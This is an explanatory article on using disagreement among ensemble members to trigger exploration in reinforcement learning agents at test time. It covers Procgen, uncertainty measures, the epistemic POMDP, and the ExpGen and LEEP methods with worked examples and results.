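# Using disagreement in an ensemble of agents to decide when to explore at test time

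## Background: unseen levels, ensembles and measures of disagreement

Test-time exploration by ensemble disagreement is a technique in reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns to act by trial and error. Developers train several networks, called the members of an ensemble, on the same task, usually from different random starting points. After training, every member receives the same input. If the members choose the same action, the agent takes it. If they differ, the agent treats this as a sign of uncertainty and may explore, switch to a cautious default or ask a person for help. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) introduced ExpGen, a system in which a separate policy trained only to explore takes over when too few members agree on an action.

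The technique was developed because agents that do well in training often fail on unseen levels. For example, an agent can learn to solve two hundred mazes and still fail on a new one. Zero-shot generalisation is success on unseen levels without further training. The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's score on its training levels and its score on unseen ones.

### Policy, reward, value and PPO

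At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as an image of a game screen, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities.

The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.999 per step, a common setting for long games, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A value function predicts the return from a given state, assuming the agent keeps following its current policy. Agents learn the value function alongside the policy, and its predictions can be wrong.

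ExpGen's reward-seeking networks learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI published in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between playing for a fixed number of steps with the current policy and going over that experience several times to update the network. These updates raise the probability of actions that turned out better than the value function predicted and lower the probability of those that turned out worse. To avoid changing the policy too much on the basis of one batch, PPO compares the new probability of each action with the old one and removes any gain from pushing their ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, this clipping averaged 0.82, against −0.39 with no limit on the change. PPO can also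 include an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the policy keeps trying different actions.

### The Procgen benchmark

Most of the evidence on ExpGen comes from Procgen, a set of 16 small video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). An algorithm generates each level, so the number of new levels is practically unlimited. In Maze, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese in a maze that ranges from 3×3 to 25×25 cells. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open the locks in front of a gem. In Jumper, a rabbit with a compass that points to a carrot must avoid spikes that kill it on contact. Every game gives the agent a 64×64 colour image and the same 15 actions, though some games need far fewer.

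Cobbe and colleagues defined two difficulty settings. In the hard setting, their default, an agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps. In the easy setting, it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which takes about three hours on a graphics processor instead of 24. Zisselman and colleagues used the easy setting. In both settings, the agent is then tested, without further training, on levels drawn from the full range the generator can produce.

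Two hundred training levels is a small number. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* announcement reports that agents need 500 to 1,000 levels before they cope with new ones, and Cobbe and colleagues found that entirely closing the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones can take as many as 10,000. The organisers of a Procgen competition on AIcrowd, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, chose 200 because in many games the gap is then neither too large nor too small to show whether a new method helps.

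To give raw scores a reference point, Cobbe and colleagues set a minimum for each game, the score of an agent whose view is masked, and a maximum, the best achievable score. On easy Maze these are 5 and 10, so an agent that sees nothing still finds the cheese about half the time. In the runs that Zisselman and colleagues report, plain PPO trained on 200 mazes averages 9.1 on those mazes and 5.6 on new ones, so it does little better on new mazes than the masked agent.

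### Exploring in training and exploring in a test episode

During training, an agent must choose at every step whether to exploit, by taking the action that looks best on its experience so far, or to explore, by taking another action in the hope of learning something that increases later reward. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) explains that with too little exploration the agent may never find the best behaviour, and with too much it collects its rewards late. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) lists the common exploration methods: taking occasional random actions, adding noise to actions, using an entropy bonus as PPO does, and giving an extra "intrinsic" reward for reaching unfamiliar states. All of these methods work through learning. The agent gives up some reward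 now, and the experience changes the network's weights, which increases its reward over many later steps.

At test time the weights stay fixed and the agent has one attempt at the level, so a detour can only help within that attempt. A network without memory produces the same probabilities whenever it receives the same screen, so an agent stuck at a junction won't choose better by staying there. Moving elsewhere can still help, even in Maze, where the whole maze is visible by default and moving reveals nothing new, because the mouse may reach a position where the network chooses correctly. A wrong turn in Maze wastes time, while a wrong move in Jumper can land the rabbit on a spike and end the episode.

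### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent can be unsure for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the situation itself, so a fair die stays unpredictable even to someone who knows everything about it. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues define both in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) and add that epistemic uncertainty is useful because one can act on it, for instance by calling in a human.

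Exploration should follow epistemic uncertainty alone. The standard example of what can otherwise go wrong is the "noisy TV", where an agent rewarded for surprise keeps watching a screen of static because it can never predict what comes next. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues argue in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) that agents have a similar problem when they most often replay the memories they predicted worst, because some of those memories are just noise.

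A single network's output does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If a policy gives left and right a probability of one half each, the two routes may be equally good, or the network may not have learned which is better. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) makes this point about language models that search for new solutions to a problem, and uses a small ensemble to tell the cases apart. The same difficulty arises in Procgen, although its games are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so the games themselves add no randomness. A good policy can still spread its probability over several actions, for example when two corridors are equally short. The mouse in Maze can also move in only four directions while the network has 15 outputs, so some outputs must duplicate others or do nothing, and training gives little reason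 to prefer one duplicate over another.

Disagreement in an ensemble is informative because its members have seen much the same data. They tend to agree where the data determine the answer, and to disagree where the data leave it open, because their answers then depend on chance differences in training. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), a study of networks that predict what happens when a simulated pusher moves a block, states that disagreement is large where a model lacks the knowledge to predict, shrinks as the model gains that knowledge, and should not be expected to measure randomness in the process. Disagreement can still miss gaps in knowledge, since members with the same design and the same data can share a mistake.

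How much the members differ thus depends on how they are trained. Reviewing the field in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025), Fredsgaard and Schmidt report that random initial weights are the main source of variety among deep networks, and that the order of the training examples contributes less. Giving each member a different sample of the data often hurts performance, because each then learns from less data. Ten members need roughly ten times the computation of one, both to train and to run.

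### Three measures of disagreement

The simplest measure is a vote count. Each of the m members picks an action, and they are in consensus if at least k of them pick the same one. ExpGen uses a rule of this type. Voting requires only the members' actions, but it discards the networks' action probabilities.

A second measure keeps the probabilities. Write pᵢ for the action probabilities of member i, p̄ for the average over all members, and H for entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The disagreement is then

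D = H(p̄) − (1/m) Σᵢ H(pᵢ) = (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The equality takes one line to check. KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) is the sum over actions of pᵢ log pᵢ − pᵢ log p̄; averaged over the members, the first term gives minus the mean entropy, and the second gives the entropy of the mean, because the pᵢ average to p̄.

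D is also the mutual information between the action and the choice of member. If we pick a member at random and let it draw an action, D is how much we learn, on average, about which member we picked by seeing the action. If all members assign the same probabilities to the actions, we learn nothing and D is zero, however spread out those probabilities are. D cannot exceed the natural logarithm of m, which is about 2.3 nats for ten members.

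The third measure uses the members' value estimates instead of their actions. Each member has its own value function, and the disagreement is the variance of their estimates for the current state. If two members forecast returns of 2 and 8, the mean is 5 and the variance is 9. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use a refined form, with networks that predict the whole distribution of possible returns. They count the variation between members as epistemic uncertainty and the spread of the averaged distribution as aleatoric. Value variance depends on the scale of the game's reward, so a threshold that suits one game may not suit another. It can also differ from the other two measures, because members may forecast very different returns and still choose the same action, or forecast the same return and choose different actions. And since each value function forecasts the return of its own member's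 policy, some of the variance may reflect only that one member plays better than another.

An example with two ensemble members and two actions shows how the vote and the mutual information can differ as measures of disagreement. "Votes differ" is the probability that the two members choose different actions when each samples from its own action probabilities.

| First member | Second member | Votes differ | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
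|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 82% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 52% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 18% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

In the top row, each member is fairly confident but they contradict each other, so the mutual information is 0.37 nats. The two members that both give (0.5, 0.5) agree completely, yet their sampled votes differ half the time. Adding members does not fix this. If ten members all gave (0.5, 0.5) and consensus required eight votes, the vote would fail on about 89% of steps. Having each member vote for its most probable action removes this sampling noise, but the members in the second row would then vote differently every time, even though their mutual information is almost zero.

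Mutual information is not the right measure in every case. Wimmer and colleagues object that it is not highest when the learner knows least. For a coin of unknown bias, a learner who finds every bias equally plausible scores 0.19 nats. One who is sure that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and finds both equally likely, scores 0.69, the highest possible, despite having ruled out nearly everything else. The measure responds more to conflict between definite opinions than to ignorance. This matters when an agent enters an unfamiliar level. If the members all answer (0.5, 0.5) because none of them recognises the screen, mutual information is zero and gives the agent no reason to explore. A vote among actions sampled from the members will often fail and send the agent exploring, which may be what it needs. But if they answer (0.5, 0.5) because both routes are good, a failed vote makes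 the agent explore unnecessarily. Wimmer and colleagues also warn that the estimate is coarse with five to ten members, the usual ensemble size for deep networks.

### Earlier uses of uncertainty in exploration

Zisselman and colleagues present ExpGen as an adaptation of Kearns and Singh's idea of choosing explicitly between exploring and exploiting. Kearns and Singh's E³ algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and marks a state as known once the counts are high enough. From a known state it computes two policies, one that earns as much as possible within the known region and one that leaves that region as fast as possible. Kearns and Singh proved that either the first policy earns nearly the best achievable return or the second has a good chance of reaching an unknown state. *TEXPLORE*, a method Hester and Stone designed for robots in 2013, uses an ensemble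 instead of counts. It trains a random forest to predict what each action will do, and treats each decision tree in the forest as one hypothesis about the world. In the example on UT Austin's *TEXPLORE* page, eight trees predict one outcome and two predict another, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.8. The agent acts on the average, so trees that predict good outcomes make it more likely to try an action, and trees that predict bad outcomes make it less likely. Bootstrapped DQN, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2016, keeps several value estimators that start from different random weights and learn from different subsets of the agent's experience. As Carrasco-Davis and colleagues describe it, the agent picks one estimator at random, as a sample of what the true values might be. All three methods use uncertainty to speed up learning in an environment where the agent keeps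 training, and none was designed for a trained agent with fixed weights in a level it has never seen.

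## Why an uncertain agent should explore: the image-guessing game and linked ensembles

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) make the theoretical case for exploring at test time in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They argue that an agent trained on a limited number of levels should not always take the action that looks best on a new level, even if it comes from the same generator and is fully visible on screen. Their main example is a guessing game.

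### The image-guessing game

In each episode, the agent sees a picture from FashionMNIST, a standard set of small clothing images in ten categories such as T-shirt and coat, and guesses its category. A correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times.

An agent that could label every picture correctly would be right on its first guess, so it would need neither memory nor randomness. Whenever an agent knows the rules of a task and sees its full state, some deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal, and standard reinforcement learning aims for one. But an agent trained on a limited number of pictures will mislabel some new ones. The picture does not change after a wrong guess, so a deterministic policy without memory repeats the same wrong answer until the episode ends.

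Suppose the agent gives a new picture a probability of 0.6 of being a T-shirt, 0.3 of being a coat and 0.1 of being a dress, and that these probabilities are accurate. If it always guesses T-shirt, it makes no errors 60% of the time and 20 errors otherwise, an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 errors.

An agent with memory can do much better by elimination, guessing T-shirt, then coat, then dress. It makes 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 errors on average, the fewest possible for any strategy. Repeating a failed label never helps, so every sensible strategy is an ordering of the labels. If the right label is in position k, the agent makes k − 1 errors, so the average is smallest when the labels are ordered from most to least probable.

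A network without memory cannot eliminate anything, but it can guess at random. Let π(y) be the probability with which it guesses label y at every step, and p(y) its belief that y is correct. If y is the true label, the agent makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average before it hits on it. The expected number of errors is then

Σ p(y)/π(y) − 1

and the task is to minimise this while the π(y) add up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, the condition for a minimum is p(y)/π(y)² = λ for every label, so π(y) must be proportional to the square root of p(y). The square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are 0.775, 0.548 and 0.316, which add up to 1.639. Dividing by that sum gives guessing probabilities of 0.473, 0.334 and 0.193. The expected number of errors is 1.639² − 1, or about 1.7. Guessing in proportion to the beliefs themselves would give 2 errors, and so would guessing all three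 labels equally often. (The limit of 20 guesses lowers these averages only slightly.)

The best memoryless policy is random only because the agent gets more than one guess. If only the first guess counted, the expected score would be linear in the guessing probabilities, so the agent should always guess the most probable label. This is the case in ordinary image classification, where a system can choose an answer without accounting for its uncertainty.

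Ghosh and colleagues also ran the game with an agent trained on 10,000 pictures using DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. To rule out poor exploration in training as the cause of any failure, they started it off with a record of every possible guess on every training picture. They compared it with an agent that follows DQN for the first guess and then picks among the ten labels at random, and with one that works by elimination. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the plain DQN agent did worst on new ones. By calculation, once its first guess has failed, it will get all 20 guesses wrong, while the agent that switches to random guessing will make about nine wrong guesses on average, including the first.

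Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, had already derived the square-root rule for a broader problem, in which an agent that doesn't know exactly what counts as success repeats a whole task until it succeeds. For example, if a cookie is in one of two jars, a policy that always opens the left jar may never find it. They also connected the rule to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a reward for acting randomly, much like the entropy bonus in PPO. In a one-step task, such an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to that action's reward. If the reward for each action is half the logarithm of the agent's belief in it, the result is exactly the square-root rule.

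### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues extend the guessing game to reinforcement learning in general. The standard model of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, and rules that determine the next state and the reward. If the agent cannot see part of the state, as in card games with hidden hands, the task is a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

The agent begins with a prior P(M), its beliefs about which world M it is in. A world is a complete set of rules for every level, including levels the agent has not seen. Training provides data D, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, P(M | D), which gives more weight to worlds consistent with the training levels. In the guessing game, a world is one way of labelling all pictures. The worlds that remain after training all label the training pictures the same way but may label a new picture differently.

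The epistemic POMDP is the task in which each episode starts with a random draw of one world from this posterior. The agent plays the whole episode in that world without knowing which one it is. Formally, the state is the pair (M, s), where s is the ordinary state, the agent observes only s, and M stays fixed until the episode ends. Write J_M(π) for the return of a policy π in world M. Then the return of π in the epistemic POMDP is

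J(π) = average of J_M(π) over worlds M drawn from P(M | D).

Expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals the agent's expected return at test time if the prior is right, meaning that the true world is a random draw from P(M). The probability that the true world is M, given everything the agent saw in training, is then P(M | D), so both expectations average over the same worlds with the same weights. The policy that does best in the epistemic POMDP therefore also has the highest expected return on new levels. This guarantee no longer holds if the prior gives the true world too little weight. A neural network's prior is implicit in its design and training, so in practice no one can check directly whether the prior is right.

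In the epistemic POMDP, the agent can see the level, such as the picture in the guessing game or the maze in Maze, but it doesn't know the rule that connects what it sees to what will happen. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure unambiguously. In the training zoos the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos it will sometimes misread the map, and if it reads maps correctly less than 95% of the time, looking through the windows is better. The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot has not seen enough maps to read new ones reliably.

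Researchers had long used POMDPs of this kind to study learning by trial and error, where an agent has many episodes to find out which world it is in. Here the agent gets only one test episode, so Ghosh and colleagues prefer policies that exploit sooner over methods such as Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while. Thompson sampling works well in the long run, but a single episode may be too short for it.

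Others have since used the same model for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot gather more. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) uses the posterior to plan during the test episode. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that an agent that adapts optimally gives up reward at test time in order to explore. It also distinguishes the epistemic POMDP from meta-learning, where an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt to another. The epistemic POMDP has only one true environment, and the others exist only in the agent's beliefs.

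### When the best action is one that no member proposes

Ghosh and colleagues prove that if we train one policy for each possible world, there may be no way to combine them into the best memoryless policy. Their example has two equally likely worlds and three actions: stay, switch 1 and switch 2. Staying always earns 0.

| Action | Reward in world A | Reward in world B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
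| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |

A policy trained in world A always chooses switch 1, and one trained in world B always chooses switch 2. An agent that has no memory and does not know which world it is in loses 0.5 per step on average with either switch or any mixture of the two, so its best policy is to stay. No member of the ensemble ever stays, because staying is second-best in both worlds. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing between the two members' actions by coin toss at each step gives an expected return of −0.5/(1 − 0.9) = −5, compared with 0 for staying.

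With memory, the agent can instead try either switch once, see whether it earns +1 or −2, and from then on use the switch that earns +1. The first step earns −0.5 on average. Every later step earns +1, and with a discount factor of 0.9 these steps are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the expected total is 8.5. An agent that knew the better switch from the start would earn 10, so starting without that knowledge lowers the expected total by only 1.5.

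The trial is worthwhile because the loss is small compared with what the agent can gain from the information. If the penalty for the wrong switch were 20 instead of 2, the first step would earn −9.5 on average, the total would be −0.5, and staying would again be better. With the original penalty, the trial is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above one third, since otherwise the later rewards count for too little to make up for the first loss.

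A similar problem arises in robot control when a motor may be wired so that a command moves the joint the opposite way. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) treats a controller that is not told which way its motors run as an agent in an epistemic POMDP. A policy that makes progress with one wiring cannot make progress with the other, so the controller has to hedge between the two unless it can infer the wiring from its recent movements.

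The advantage of adapting can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue this for language models that reason in steps. In their example, a model walks down a branching tree that ends in four equally likely answers, only one of them correct. A fixed deterministic policy always goes to the same answer and succeeds a quarter of the time, and each further level of the tree halves that chance. A policy that learns an answer was wrong, goes back and tries another always finds the correct one eventually. The researchers built a training method on this idea. On mathematics problems, their models needed up to 50% fewer tokens (pieces of text) than models trained with GRPO, a common method that does not model this uncertainty. How often a model went back to reconsider did not correlate strongly with how well it did, and Zhang and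 colleagues attribute the gain to more efficient exploration.

### Two simple remedies that fail

Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy that is optimal in nearly every possible world can still do worse than acting at random. Take two worlds again, with the actions stay and switch. Switching gives a reward of +1 in world A, which has probability 1 − ε, and −c in world B, which has probability ε. Always switching is optimal in world A, but its average reward per step is 1 − (c + 1)ε, which is negative when c is greater than 1/ε − 1. With ε = 0.01 and c = 200, the agent loses 1.01 per step on average, even though its policy is optimal in 99% of worlds. A random agent switches half the time and loses about 0.5.

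The random agent does better only because it takes the harmful action half as often, and staying would be better than what either agent does. The example still shows a risk for ensembles. If each of ten members trained in a world drawn from this posterior, all ten would have trained in world A with a probability of about 90%. They would then all agree on switching, and their disagreement would be zero in the one situation where the stakes are high.

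The guessing game suggests another remedy, making the policy random everywhere, but this can fail. PPO's entropy bonus and occasional random actions both make the policy random to some extent. Ghosh and colleagues give a counterexample using a tree with n levels. At each level the agent goes left or right, and at the bottom it either finds the goal or returns to the top. There are two equally likely worlds, one with the goal at the far left and one with it at the far right.

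The best memoryless policy picks left or right with equal probability at the top, where the agent does not know which way to go. After that, it always turns left in the left half of the tree and right in the right half. Each attempt succeeds with probability one half, so the agent needs two attempts on average. A fully deterministic policy finds the goal in one world and never in the other. A policy that is random at every level also does badly, because one wrong turn anywhere makes the attempt fail. If it turns the wrong way 10% of the time below the top, it needs about five attempts on average in a tree with ten levels and about 350 in a tree with fifty.

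This limits what follows from Eysenbach and Levine's result. Maximum-entropy learning gives the best memoryless policy when the rewards match the agent's beliefs about the goal in the right way, but a fixed entropy bonus does not depend on those beliefs. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that an optimal agent might act deterministically in mazes like those it trained on and explore at random in mazes where it is less confident.

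Evidence from Procgen is consistent with this. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO on 200 levels of each of eight games, not including Maze, and tested the same networks on new levels in two ways. The agent either sampled its actions from the network's probabilities, as PPO does in training, or always took the most probable action. Keshari also measured the score of an agent that acts at random.

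| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |

In Miner and Heist, the deterministic version scored below random play in all six runs. A plausible reason, given by Ghosh and colleagues but not isolated by Keshari, is that the agent repeats a failing sequence of moves that random play would eventually escape. Keshari did test another explanation. Because some of Procgen's 15 outputs are duplicates, a network may split its preference for one direction over several of them and make a different action look best. Adding up the duplicates before choosing did not help, and scores in Miner and Heist stayed below random play. The deterministic version did better in FruitBot and BossFight, so neither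 rule is right for every game.

### LEEP: randomness where the members differ

Computing the exact posterior over worlds is infeasible for games with images as input. Ghosh and colleagues therefore built Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP (LEEP), which approximates the posterior with a few resampled sets of training levels and trains one policy on each.

LEEP draws levels from the 200 training levels at random, with replacement, to form a new set for each of four policies. If each set consists of 200 draws, it contains about 127 different levels, some of them more than once, and misses the rest. Each policy then learns with PPO, playing only levels from its own set. After every round of play, PPO updates each policy to earn more reward, as usual, and also to stay close to a combined policy built from all four. The loss for member i is

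L(πᵢ) = L_PPO(πᵢ) + α × average of KL(πᵢ ‖ π)

where π is the combined policy, KL is the measure of distance between probability distributions used in the previous section, the average runs over the states that member i visits, and α sets the strength of the penalty. LEEP uses α = 1. At test time, the agent samples its actions from π.

To build the combined policy, LEEP takes the highest probability that any member gives to each action, then rescales these values to add up to 1. Suppose three members give (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to left, right and up, and the fourth gives (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). The highest values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, which add up to 1.85 before rescaling.

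| Combination rule | Left | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value, rescaled (LEEP) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Plain average | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Under LEEP's rule, the single dissenting member counts as much as the other three together. Ghosh and colleagues call the rule optimistic because it gives weight to any action that at least one member favours. They chose it because the best action in an epistemic POMDP can look poor in most worlds, or in all of them.

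The rule for combining the members also affects the penalty. In this example each of the four members is 0.47 nats from the combined policy, so training pushes each majority member as hard as the dissenter. With a plain average, the dissenter would be 0.98 nats away and the others 0.16, so the penalty would mainly push the dissenter toward the majority. The mean penalty would then equal the mutual information D from the previous section.

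The penalty discourages memorisation. On a level that only one member has trained on, the combined policy includes the choices of members that have never seen the level. If the trained member has learned some peculiarity of that level, its policy diverges from the others and is penalised, so it keeps the behaviour only if the extra reward exceeds the penalty. The penalty also removes differences that have no effect on the game. In Miner, for example, three outputs move the player left, and members that use different ones lose no reward by settling on the same one.

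The reasoning behind the penalty is a lower bound on the return of the combined policy. Suppose the posterior consists of n worlds, with a policy πᵢ for each. If r_max is the largest reward possible in one step and γ the discount factor, then any memoryless policy π satisfies

J(π) ≥ (1/n) Σ Jᵢ(πᵢ) − [√2 r_max / ((1 − γ)² n)] Σ E√KL(πᵢ ‖ π)

where Jᵢ is the return in world i, and E averages over the states that πᵢ visits there. The proof starts from the return of πᵢ in its own world and asks how much is lost by acting as π instead. The loss at one step is at most the difference between the two sets of action probabilities multiplied by the most that one action can matter, which is of the order of r_max/(1 − γ). Adding up the steps brings in another factor of 1/(1 − γ). Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then bounds the difference between the probabilities by the square root of the KL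 divergence.

The members must therefore do well in their own worlds and be easy for one policy to imitate. Policies trained separately may do well in their own worlds but be very hard for one policy to imitate, like the two specialists in the two-world example. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that if α is at least as large as the coefficient in front of the sum, training the members jointly on the penalised objective produces a combined policy that is optimal for the n sampled worlds. If every member copied the optimal policy, the penalty would be zero and the objective would equal that policy's return. The members found by training must score at least as high, and the lower bound guarantees that the combined policy's return is at least that score.

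The bound is very loose. In the two-world example with γ = 0.9, it guarantees only that choosing between the switches by coin toss returns at least about −225, although the true return is −5 and no policy can do worse than −20. The guarantee also does not carry over to LEEP in practice. With γ = 0.999, four members and rewards of at most 1, the theorem requires α to be at least about 350,000, but LEEP uses 1. LEEP also drops the square root and computes the penalty's gradient with a shortcut common in PPO. The theorem explains the form of the penalty, but its strength was chosen through experiments on Maze.

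LEEP chooses every action by the same rule, with no threshold, no separate exploration policy and no memory of what it has tried. How randomly it acts depends on how far the ensemble members differ. If all four members in the example agreed on (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the combined policy would be the same and would go left 90% of the time. With one member disagreeing, it goes left and right almost equally often. The agent therefore acts more randomly where the members disagree, as needed in the tree example, but it samples a new action independently at every step. In a corridor, an agent that chooses left or right with equal probability at each step needs 100 steps on average to get ten squares from where it started.

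### Results on Procgen

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP in 2021 on Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, four games in which earlier work had found large generalisation gaps. They trained on 200 easy levels, averaged five runs, and compared LEEP with PPO with an entropy bonus. LEEP's four policies together received as much play as the single PPO policy, so each saw about a quarter as much, but each went through as many updates as PPO. Four was the most policies that fitted into the memory of their graphics processors without slowing training considerably. A run of 50 million steps on one game took about five hours on four processors.

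The conference paper plots results up to about 50 million steps. It reports that LEEP beat PPO on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish with less variation between runs. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022), a doctoral thesis by one of the co-authors, gives numerical results for 25 million steps, which the table shows beside the minimum and maximum scores from Cobbe and colleagues.

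| Game | Agent that cannot see | PPO | Four policies, no penalty | LEEP | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 | 5.11 ± 0.24 | 5.78 | 6.53 ± 0.12 | 10 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 2.84 ± 0.46 | 3.30 | 3.73 ± 0.45 | 10 |
| BigFish | 1 | 3.89 ± 1.64 | 1.57 | 4.16 ± 0.42 | 40 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 1.68 ± 0.33 | 0.65 | 1.69 ± 0.18 | 19 |

Maze is the only one of the four games with a clear, sizeable gain. LEEP covered about 31% of the distance between the score of an agent that cannot see and a perfect score, and PPO covered about 2%. In Dodgeball, LEEP and PPO were level at 25 million steps, so any advantage for LEEP appeared later in training, and both scored close to an agent that cannot see. In BigFish, both scored far below the maximum.

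On Heist, PPO scores 2.84, which is below both the score of an agent that cannot see the screen and the 3.15 that Keshari measured for random play. LEEP's 3.73 is slightly above both, so its gain over PPO still leaves it close to chance. Keshari's runs used a different training set-up, so the comparison is approximate, but their results are similar. Extending PPO's training on Heist to 25 million steps raised its score on training levels to 6.94, about twice the score of random play on those levels, but did not improve its score on new levels.

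The difference on Maze was more striking with fewer training levels. With only 50, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than the untrained network's. LEEP's score did not fall in this way.

The researchers then removed or changed parts of LEEP to see which mattered. On Maze, an ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Replacing the "max" rule with the plain average also lowered the score. Distral is an older method for learning several tasks at once that also keeps its policies close to a shared one. It sped up learning on the training levels but did not match LEEP on new ones.

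Without the penalty, the ensemble scored well below a single PPO policy in BigFish and Dodgeball. Each member trained on only a quarter of the experience, and the penalty lets members learn from one another, so it may help partly by making up for the divided data. If so, randomness in the right places is only part of the reason for LEEP's scores.

Rahme also varied the size of the ensemble on Maze. One member scored 5.11, two scored 5.85, four 6.53 and eight 6.91. Each member received the same number of updates, so the gain from four to eight members required more experience overall. Rahme also tried penalty strengths from 0 to 100 and describes the scores for strengths between 0.1 and 10 as roughly consistent. That holds reasonably well for Maze, where they ran from 5.94 to 6.54. In BigFish they ranged from 2.85 to 4.16 and in Dodgeball from 0.78 to 1.69, with the best score at a strength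 of 1 in both games.

The optimal policy in an epistemic POMDP generally uses memory, so a further experiment tested whether memory alone would be enough to perform well on new levels. The researchers gave PPO a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, and trained it to identify the current level from the episode so far. The network identified the training level correctly more than 99% of the time. The policy that used its output scored 5.25 on new mazes, against PPO's 5.11, and did no better than PPO in the other three games. This is what the theory predicts. During training the agent could always tell which level it was in and learn what to do there, so it was never rewarded for trying something, noticing that it had failed and changing course. An agent has to train under uncertainty to learn that behaviour.

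In *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, a plain-language account of the work, Ghosh (2021) calls LEEP "only a crude approximation" of the epistemic POMDP. Four resampled sets of levels are a small sample of all the worlds that fit the training data. Zisselman and colleagues later compared ExpGen with LEEP and other methods on all 16 Procgen games.

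## Training a policy whose only aim is to explore

When LEEP's members disagree, its agent picks at random among the actions they favour, one step at a time, and explores the level slowly. ExpGen instead passes control to a separate network, the exploration policy, which has learned to travel through a level. This network is trained with a reward for reaching parts of the level that look new, not with the game's reward. Zisselman and colleagues trained both the exploration policy and the reward-seeking policies on 200 levels, and found that the exploration policy lost much less of its skill on new levels.

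### State entropy and action entropy

The exploration policy maximises state entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its time over states. If d(s) is the share of an episode that the agent spends in state s, then

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

Training maximizes the policy's state entropy over one episode, averaged over the training levels. An agent that never moves has a state entropy of zero. One that divides its time equally among four rooms has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, and one that spends half its time in one room and splits the rest equally among the other three has an entropy of 1.24.

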